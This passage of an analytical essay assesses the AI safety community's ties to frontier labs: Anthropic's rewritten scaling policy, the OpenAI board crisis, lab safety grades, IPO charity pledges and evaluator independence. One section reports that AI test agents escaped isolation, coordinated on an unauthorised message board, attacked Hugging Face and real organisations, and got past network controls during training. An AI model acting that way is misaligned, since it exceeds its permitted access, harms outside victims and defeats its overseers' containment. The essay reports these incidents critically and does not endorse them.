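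Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready without pausing, possibly for years. He thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, because some close competitors would welcome the chance to overtake it and the evidence of danger would probably be too ambiguous to alarm anyone else. For example, Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. He also felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because concluding otherwise would have stopped work.

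The merits of the new policy depend mainly on whether he is right about rivals. The pledge was worth keeping if a pause by the leading safety-minded lab would have moved governments to act, but if a pause would only have changed the order of the leaders, the pledge was distorting Anthropic's assessments without any benefit. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

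The change also drew complaints about trust. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to, unlike vaguer assurances about not pushing the frontier. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how much the company benefited from people who acted on its promises. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, though one reader asked where he had called it empty in advance.

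*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies by someone who was helping to refine them, listed a higher chance of a pause among their benefits. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core aim. Whatever the intention, Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had led to a pause, so that benefit can't be counted. The safety community also can't assume that its own people inside a lab will defend the strictest rules, since one of its best-known members led the effort to remove this one.

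The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the findings that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

### The OpenAI board

Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board gave it more potential influence than any hire could, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. Karnofsky held the seat from 2017 to 2021. In that time OpenAI created its for-profit company, took Microsoft's first $1 billion and trained GPT-3. The public record has no example of the board blocking a release in those years. Karnofsky may have influenced decisions in private, as Moskovitz believes, but outsiders cannot check this.

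He left because his wife had co-founded Anthropic, a rival. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. By 2023 Musk and Reid Hoffman had also left, and the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. McCauley also had ties to effective altruism.

On 17 November 2023 the other four directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

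Toner and McCauley supplied two of the four votes, so there would have been no majority without them, but they also needed Sutskever and D'Angelo, whose seats did not depend on the foundation's grant. It is also doubtful that the removal was an attempt to reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI, summarising a review by the law firm WilmerHale, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the directors had also spoken of candour rather than danger. The two explanations overlap, because a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety either.

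The attempt to remove Altman left the community with less control over OpenAI. It had two sympathetic directors before the vote and neither of them afterwards, and Altman had shown that the staff and the largest investor would side with him. Karnofsky's replacement on the board had a vote and used it to remove Altman. This weakens the argument, made by some people who still defend buying the seat, that the mistake was failing to hold on to it. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

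### Conduct in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether the labs would behave carefully when something went wrong. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach was in April.

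Both labs failed to keep test agents inside the test, a basic precaution, despite their safety staff. Anthropic's disclosure counts in its favour, though it came two weeks after Hugging Face had drawn public attention to such attacks. A lab that searches for breaches and reports them will look worse than one that never searches.

OpenAI and Anthropic then both paused some of their work. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, and Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. For two weeks OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several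 weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got past network controls during training, and the company paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

There is no public account of who inside the labs asked for these pauses, so it is easy to give the safety staff too much credit. OpenAI had lost many of its safety-minded researchers, several of them to Anthropic, yet it stopped more work than Anthropic did. Its accident was also larger, a victim had gone public, and by September it faced a Senate inquiry. Fear of the consequences could explain most of what it did. The staff's influence shows more clearly in the procedure. OpenAI had a "Critical" category with controls attached because it had adopted the kind of framework METR and Anthropic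 had promoted. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. The pauses don't refute him, since most followed accidents and the August ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Amodei's proposal fits the reasoning behind the new RSP, under which Anthropic slows down only if others do. Admitting evaluators is a real concession, but a small one compared with slowing down. Amodei has talked about the danger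 for longer than most of his rivals, so he might have made such a call without a crisis. But he made it two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when few people needed persuading that there was a problem.

### Labs the community did not build

Supporters can point out that labs without the community's help look worse. The three labs the community backed ranked highest in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scores, which use evidence collected up to 3 June.

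| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

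The three labs average 2.32 and the other six companies average 0.75. The community's support is only one of several possible reasons for this wide gap. Founders who already cared about safety were more likely to seek the community's money and staff, so part of the difference existed before any support arrived. The three labs are also among the richest and most closely watched AI companies, and the Chinese companies answer to a different government. The companies' grades differ least on existential safety, the category closest to catastrophic risk, because even the leaders got only a D+.

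The scoring may also favour labs that share the community's outlook. The institute is part of the safety community, and Tallinn co-founded it. Its panel graded companies partly on what they publish and on their answers to a survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, which it lets anyone download and modify. Companies that disclose little may well also have poor safety practices, but the index cannot show how much of a low grade comes from each.

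xAI is an especially awkward comparison because Musk founded it. Anyone who counts him as a member of the safety community when adding up OpenAI's donations has to count xAI as one of the community's labs too, and its F brings the average of the four down to 1.90. Anyone who leaves him out keeps the wide gap but has to leave out his donations too.

The support also affected other labs, several of which copied the idea of a safety framework from Anthropic. The gap between the supported labs and the rest is therefore smaller than the community's effect on safety practice. But Meta, which had no director or grant from the community, still rose from sixth place to fourth in about half a year, at a time when companies were publishing fuller frameworks ahead of American and European legal deadlines.

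## Investment returns spent on safety work

Supporters also argue that an investor who fears AI can sell a lab's shares after they rise and spend the money on safety work outside the lab. In his 2025 reply to Remmelt Ellen, Jaan Tallinn described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety".

If Tallinn buys shares that an indifferent investor would otherwise have bought, the lab is no better funded than before. If AI then advances quickly, his shares rise and he has more to give to safety work, whereas the indifferent investor would have spent the profit on something else. Tallinn added that his giving is "more needed in the worlds where AI progresses faster", so he would have the most money when the danger was greatest. If his money displaced nobody, as may have happened at Anthropic, the safety work also has to make up for the extra AI development his investment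 paid for.

In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, Tallinn said he had backed companies doing fundamental AI research "not to make money", and had tried to buy only enough to have a voice because he did not want to accelerate them. He told founders that he was investing his own money and could give up profits if that did good, which is harder for venture capitalists, who manage other people's money. Paying for safety work out of profits makes that promise harder to keep, because if he persuaded a lab to give up a lucrative product, he would also be cutting his own budget for grants.

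### A bet on fast progress

The policy treats AI shares as a kind of insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that fast and slow progress are equally likely. A donor can hold AI shares, which will be worth $50 million if progress is fast and $10 million if it is slow, or an ordinary fund worth $30 million either way. The average is the same. If each million does three units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, the expected good is

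*AI shares: ½ × 50 × 3 + ½ × 10 × 1 = 80*

*ordinary fund: ½ × 30 × 3 + ½ × 30 × 1 = 60*

The shares do more good than the fund only because money is assumed to do more good when progress is fast. If each million did a third of a unit of good in the fast case, the shares would do about 13 units of good and the fund 20. Tallinn's claim about need does not establish that money does more good when progress is fast, because a field with very little time left may need money badly and still be unable to use it.

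The donor must also be able to sell the shares. Tallinn conceded that this is a big constraint on his giving and that his policy does not work too well if powerful AI arrives very soon. In the example, the shares beat the fund only if the donor can spend at least 73 per cent of the $50 million in time.

Anthropic listed on the stock market five and a half years after Tallinn led its first funding round. Some owners sold their shares earlier, including FTX's bankruptcy estate, whose sale funded no safety work.

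Another limit is what Tallinn calls sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether a grant will lower the risk or raise it. He told Ellen that it comes up repeatedly when his grant-makers debate applications. Feedback training is an example, because it began as safety research and ended up in ChatGPT. If six out of ten grants each lower the risk by one unit and the other four each raise it by one, the ten together lower it by two units rather than ten.

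Investment returns do little good if the donor spends them on the wrong things, and Ellen thought Tallinn's priorities for grants on regulation were too soft. The priorities included committees able to veto dangerous projects, speed limits on AI training and a global off-switch. Ellen expected companies to find loopholes or overrule the committees, and would rather have paid organisers who were already fighting the construction of data centres. Tallinn agreed that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

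### What the early investors have paid out

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his donations, provides the clearest record of money actually granted. Ellen counted about $16 million in grants in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said about half of his giving does not appear on the fund's list, so his total for 2024 may have been around $80 million.

These grants are weak evidence for the policy, because little of the money probably came from investments in the labs. Tallinn said that a shortage of cash and the price of cryptocurrencies limited what he could give, which suggests that he was drawing on other wealth. Google's purchase of DeepMind turned one of his AI stakes into cash, but he owned only about 1 per cent of the company, which would have brought him about $5 million if Google paid $500 million.

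The size of Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic stake is not public. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* suggests it could bring him tens of billions of dollars, depending on how far later rounds diluted it and whether he has already sold some. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Mint uses, a $20 billion stake would be about 1.4 per cent of the company. That is plausible for someone who led the first round, but it is a guess.

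More is known about Dustin Moskovitz's stake. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into an unnamed non-profit in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting relayed in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes put the shares at $500 million in November 2025 and later at up to 0.8 per cent of the company. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, as Ruwitch (2026) reported, and

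*0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion*

This is an upper limit, because if the couple had owned 0.8 per cent all along, the $500 million estimate would imply that the company was worth only about $62 billion in November 2025, when it was probably worth much more.

Even so, $7.7 billion is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed to all its causes since 2014. Moskovitz and Tuna have given up any personal profit, though their non-profit will still have a bigger budget if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz does not seem pleased with the result. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reprints part of a New York Times article in which he says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety". The article also reports his worry that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control.

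No public evidence links these shares to a particular safety project. Substack writer Kevin Bass alleges that they help fund METR, which tests Anthropic's models, but Protos did not check his claims. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, shows $10.1 billion in assets but does not mention Anthropic.

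Tracing individual dollars may also miss part of the effect. A donor who expects a windfall can spend other wealth sooner, so Anthropic's rise in value could have increased grants before anyone sold a share. Coefficient Giving seems to have reasoned this way in July 2026, when it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work. Global health grants are a benefit, but they do not lower catastrophic risk.

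### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 956 million of them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). The sums now promised to good causes far exceed anything the early investors have given.

Anthropic's own largest commitment is a new public benefit fund. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah, October) reported that the fund would receive 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approved. The company would own the fund outright, and the board could add another 2 per cent each time Anthropic's value rose by half. The next such rise would put the shares at about $124.50 each. So the fund, like Tallinn's policy, would have more to give when the company does well.

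Anthropic also matches shares that its employees give to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. In its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had reserved more than 550 million shares for the match. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports TechCrunch's estimate of the combined total of the fund, the employees' gifts and the match. TechCrunch used the number of reserved shares to estimate what employees had pledged, so the employees' gifts are the least certain part of the total.

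The $156 billion excludes the founders. Each of the seven holds about 240 million shares, according to the prospectus (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). They have promised to give away 80 per cent, which at $83 a share comes to about $112 billion (7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8), the same figure as in Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges are voluntary and can be withdrawn, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS points out.

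| Money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022 | About $16 million | Granted, probably from other wealth |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | About $41 million | Granted, probably from other wealth |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares | At most $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation | In a non-profit; press estimate of the size |
| Tallinn's Anthropic shares | Perhaps tens of billions | Press estimate; stake not public |
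| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $80 billion at $95 a share | Company commitment |
| Anthropic's match for employees' gifts | $53 billion at $95 a share | Shares in reserve |
| Employees' gifts | $23 billion at $95 a share | Estimate of pledges |
| Founders' gifts | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary pledges |

TechCrunch used a price of about $95, close to the first day's closing price of $97.17. The shares fell 13 per cent the next day and were below $83 by 24 November, within a week of the listing. At $83, the $156 billion estimate would be $136 billion.

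### How much would go to catastrophic risk

Nobody has published a breakdown of the money by cause, but early signs suggest that catastrophic risk will get a minority of it. Anthropic's fund is meant to increase the benefits of AI, an aim broad enough to cover almost any cause. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company suggesting large donations to traditional non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people. The first money promised is $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs, which is not work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic also says the fund will not pay for lobbying, so it cannot campaign for the laws that many people in the safety community think matter most.

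ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that, according to experts, Anthropic's regulatory filings give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. A fund that Anthropic owns could spend every dollar within its rules without addressing catastrophic risk.

Anthropic employees may give more to safety work. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that employees' money will probably go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and the antipoverty and wild-animal charities that Pollard interviewed also hope for a share.

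### Whether more money buys more safety

METR announced $71 million of new funding commitments over six months in 2026, a rate of $142 million a year. At that rate, the $7.7 billion upper limit on the value of Moskovitz's shares would fund METR for 54 years. Even a small part of the promised money would therefore be very large compared with the organisations that now exist to spend it.

Safety work also needs skilled people. If Anthropic already employs most of them, outside groups will have to train new researchers or hire Anthropic's. The recent listing has made Anthropic's staff harder to recruit with a salary, though some might leave because they no longer need a salary.

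Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, runs one of the simplest programmes in charity, but it still had to spend months preparing for the expected money. It also needed investment to build a supply chain for the $15 phones recipients use to get their payments. Training someone to find hidden flaws in an AI system takes much longer.

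The money could still be useful, because computing power for experiments is expensive and academics and non-profits have far less of it than the labs. According to Ellen, some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators could not make all the grants they wanted, which suggests that worthwhile projects went unfunded. Tallinn replied that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant, and there is no fixed line between the projects they want to fund and the rest.

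The need for independence limits what the money can buy. METR accepts free use of AI labs' models for testing but refuses their money, so Anthropic's fund could not pay it, though private donors could. Bass's allegations raised the question of whether donors whose money comes from Anthropic shares are independent enough.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put shares into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later, so a gift may reach a charity years after the employee makes it. Adam Nash, who runs a company that provides such funds, expects people working in AI to give quickly, but he has a business interest in saying so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones, but he finds that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

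### Counting only what arrives

A pledge counts as a result only once the money has arrived and paid for something. Before then, an assessor can discount it:

*safety spending = pledged sum × share that arrives × share for catastrophic risk × share spent in time*

Suppose that 70 per cent of the $136 billion arrives, 15 per cent of that goes to catastrophic risk, and charities spend half of it before the most dangerous systems appear. They would then have spent about $7 billion in time, less than a twentieth of $156 billion. All three percentages are invented, and optimists will want higher ones, but skipping any of these steps means assuming that its share is 100 per cent. The benefit would be smaller still because some of the $7 billion would not lower the risk and might raise it.

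Employees who pledge shares to charity may leave before they receive them. *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (Stock, 2026) describes a former Anthropic employee whose interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares.

It is as easy to count the same money twice here as it was with OpenAI's early donations, because an employee's gift may pass through a donor-advised fund and a grant-maker before it reaches a research group. The research group's spending is the safest figure to use, because any safety benefit comes from that spending.

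The last adjustment is for what the givers would have done without the community's support. For Tallinn and Moskovitz, the gain is the return on their Anthropic shares minus what they would have earned and given away from another investment. For the founders, the gain depends on whether Anthropic would have existed without the support. According to Pollard, Amodei and Jared Kaplan were discussing which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students, so they might well have made the same pledges if venture capitalists had funded Anthropic instead. In that case, none of the $112 billion should be credited to the support. If Anthropic would never have started, the founders' gifts should be credited to the support, but so should all the acceleration that Anthropic caused.

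## What the ties cost in independence and advocacy

Many donors hope that profits from Anthropic's shares will pay for people who hold AI companies to account. The same money may make those people slower to criticise Anthropic. This matters for catastrophic risk because governments, journalists and lab staff rely on outside critics to tell them when a lab is being reckless. Lost criticism raises the risk only if it would have been true and would have changed what somebody did. That is hard to establish because there is no record of criticism that nobody made.

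Ties to a lab can weaken a critic through money, friends and family, agreements not to speak, or the wish to keep access to the lab or get a job there. These pressures need different remedies. A donor can sell shares and a lab can release former staff from those agreements, but no policy can remove ties of friendship or family.

### Money

Wei Dai refused to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of it, and because he feared that owning shares would bias both his thinking and what he said in its favour. Biased thinking is the worse danger, because investors can admit that they feel pressure to keep quiet but cannot admit a bias they haven't noticed. An Anthropic employee who owns shares has written that the shares do not affect their decisions much. That may be true, but an employee with an unnoticed bias would sincerely write the same thing.

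Dai gave up returns that he could have spent on safety work. Nobody can tell whether his refusal made him a better critic without knowing what he would have written as a shareholder.

Remmelt Ellen warned Tallinn that investing in a company makes criticising it later socially harder. He suggested that investors publish their worries about a lab before they buy shares, so that engineers thinking of joining could read them and executives would have to answer them. Tallinn agreed that buying shares can look like an endorsement, but said it was not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

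People who live on grants face a similar pressure. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017, although it is inconsistent about what the dollar total covers. It also describes how suddenly such money can stop. Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests labs' safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant, and that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depended on AI companies listing their shares.

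Redwood had just helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and nobody has shown that the grant affected its findings. But a group whose income can fall to almost nothing in a year has a strong reason to keep its largest donor happy, even if the donor never asks for anything.

### Family and friends

Besides Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei, Open Philanthropy disclosed with its 2017 grant that his housemates Dario Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to the foundation. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in identifying OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs, and had consulted the advisers about the grant. It did not name those advisers, so Dario Amodei and Christiano may not have been among them. If they were, the foundation based its judgement of OpenAI partly on the advice of OpenAI's own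 staff.

The foundation saw the friendships as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate, and they probably did. But they would also have made it more painful to conclude three years later that the grant had failed. Disclosure lets readers discount what a foundation says about its friends, but it doesn't help the foundation judge those friends.

Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei and has said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the marriage. She did not plan to sell all her Anthropic shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

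A reader of one of his disclosures guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. About a year after joining Anthropic, he led the rewrite that dropped the company's pledge to pause. His reasons may be sound, and his family has less at stake than the guess implies because it has pledged most of its shares to charity. Even so, the safety community can no longer treat him as a neutral party, although he is one of its most experienced judges of such questions.

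Backers could not always have both influence inside a lab and the freedom to advocate outside it. Luke Muehlhauser, Tallinn's choice for Anthropic's board, resigned his seat because it conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy, which included policy advocacy. One critic wondered whether something was wrong at Anthropic if a director could not also campaign for strict regulation. Muehlhauser kept his freedom to advocate, but the community lost a sympathetic director.

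### Agreements not to speak

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, said he had signed only to keep his shares. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from them.

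These agreements probably most affected the people the community had encouraged to work at OpenAI, since they were the most likely to leave over safety. The 2017 grant had given Karnofsky a role in overseeing safety and governance at OpenAI. When asked about such agreements in 2022, the year after he left its board, he said that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. He therefore could not say whether staff who saw problems were free to describe them, though OpenAI may have introduced the strictest terms after he left.

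Confidentiality also weakens testimony in a lab's favour. The early Anthropic employee who rejected Ellen's critique said their view rested partly on non-public information, which readers cannot check. This employee's written conditions for quitting sensibly rule out counting pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. But the full list is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has met any of the conditions.

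### Access and jobs

No law requires a lab to let METR test its unreleased models, so METR has to consider whether a harsh report might lead the lab not to invite it back. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

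METR now has much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does not take Anthropic's money, but its staff's use of Anthropic's offices, computers and internal tools makes it harder to argue that METR is operationally independent.

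Gyges (2026) makes the most sweeping objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Accountants would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

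Plenty of accountants have never met a given client, but very few people can test a frontier model, and many of them trained alongside lab staff. Applying the accountants' rule strictly today might leave nobody to do the work. That is a reason to accept METR as the best evaluator available, but it does not support Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have state authority.

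The prospect of a job, like the prospect of access, can lead people to soften their criticism. Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and because so much of the field's talent works there, many critics and grant-makers probably expect to apply one day. There is no public case of anyone softening a criticism to get hired, but such a case would be hard to find, since usually only the applicant would know.

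### The allegation against METR

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator for every lab, Kevin Bass published a post on X that combined several of these worries. Bass (2026) alleged that METR depends on the growth of Anthropic shares that Moskovitz had put into his foundation, and so cannot risk harming the company. He also alleged that the same donors fund journalism about the dangers of AI, and that this journalism increases demand for evaluators. He called for a congressional investigation. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos reported on it.

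| Bass's claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares are in a charitable foundation | True. Moskovitz says they are all in "our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unconfirmed. The foundation's latest tax filing groups private holdings together without naming Anthropic |
| Good Ventures is the overwhelming funder of METR's network | Unproven for METR, whose list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving but is incomplete |
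| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | False as stated. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge |
| The same donors fund journalism about AI danger | Partly true. Coefficient Giving records $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which says donors do not control its reporting |

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor, part of a non-profit that Christiano founded, received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. This is the direct funding link on record. It is old, and the amount is small compared with METR's recent fundraising.

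Bass also exaggerates how much METR would lose if Anthropic failed. Even if the Anthropic shares were worth the full $7.7 billion and came on top of the $10.1 billion in Good Ventures' tax filing, they would be about 43 per cent of the total rather than a majority. The foundation has many other commitments, but it could fund METR for decades without the shares if it wanted to.

METR replies that it refuses money from labs and also donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. Protos reports that, according to METR's conflict-of-interest policy, nobody has paid it for an assessment that identifies a company.

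That rule covers labs and their employees but not their investors. METR's published donors include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and people acting on recommendations from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first round. These links are better documented than the one Bass emphasised. However, METR does not say how much money came through either, and the sums may be small.

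Berger replied for Coefficient Giving that it did not literally receive the shares. This is accurate but narrow, because Good Ventures is its founding partner and pays for much of its grant-making. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose close relationships that might create a conflict, which its policy defines as one between an individual's private interests and official duties. Shares held by a charity are not an individual's private interest, so a foundation could follow such a policy while its budget depended on the value of a lab that its grantees assess.

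Better disclosure would settle much of the dispute. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so anyone can work out how far Epoch depends on that donor. METR names many supporters but gives no amounts on its main funding page. In its account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) includes funding among the subjects it assigns a secrecy level. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but METR could, without naming anyone, publish the percentage of its income that comes from people or foundations that own shares in the labs.

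### What the ties cost in politics

Tallinn's investments did not win the labs' support for the policy he publicly called for. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published a letter calling on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn signed it, but Hassabis, whose company he had backed, Dario Amodei, whose company he partly owned, and Altman did not. Two months later all three lab leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement did not commit them to any action.

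Tallinn kept speaking out despite his shares, but owning them gave his opponents an easy reply. He says people often ask him why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it.

The community has also been on both sides of fights over regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the center had received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

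OpenAI would presumably have opposed the bill no matter who had funded the lab in 2017. Anthropic's effect is harder to judge, because without the community's money it might not have taken part in the debate. Its qualified approval helped the sponsors, but its earlier objections had helped weaken the bill, and legislators could hardly dismiss objections from the lab best known for caution.

The same problem arose again in autumn 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a dispute about it between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a company's system. Tallinn, Anthropic's first lead investor, had included committees able to veto dangerous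 projects in his grant priorities, so the company appeared to be asking for weaker government powers than he wanted.

Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made. It had supported export controls on chips and SB 53, California's later law on AI safety disclosures, delayed a model called Mythos, and clashed with the US Department of War. The essay accepts that these were substantial sacrifices, but judges the draft bill not clearly better than no law. Both men could be right, since a company can make real sacrifices and still lobby against the limits that would restrict it most.

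Officials have used the ties to dismiss the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Bass made the same charge against the whole community. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) called the concerns of current and former Anthropic employees "manufactured". The article is partisan commentary, but officials repeat this kind of argument to voters.

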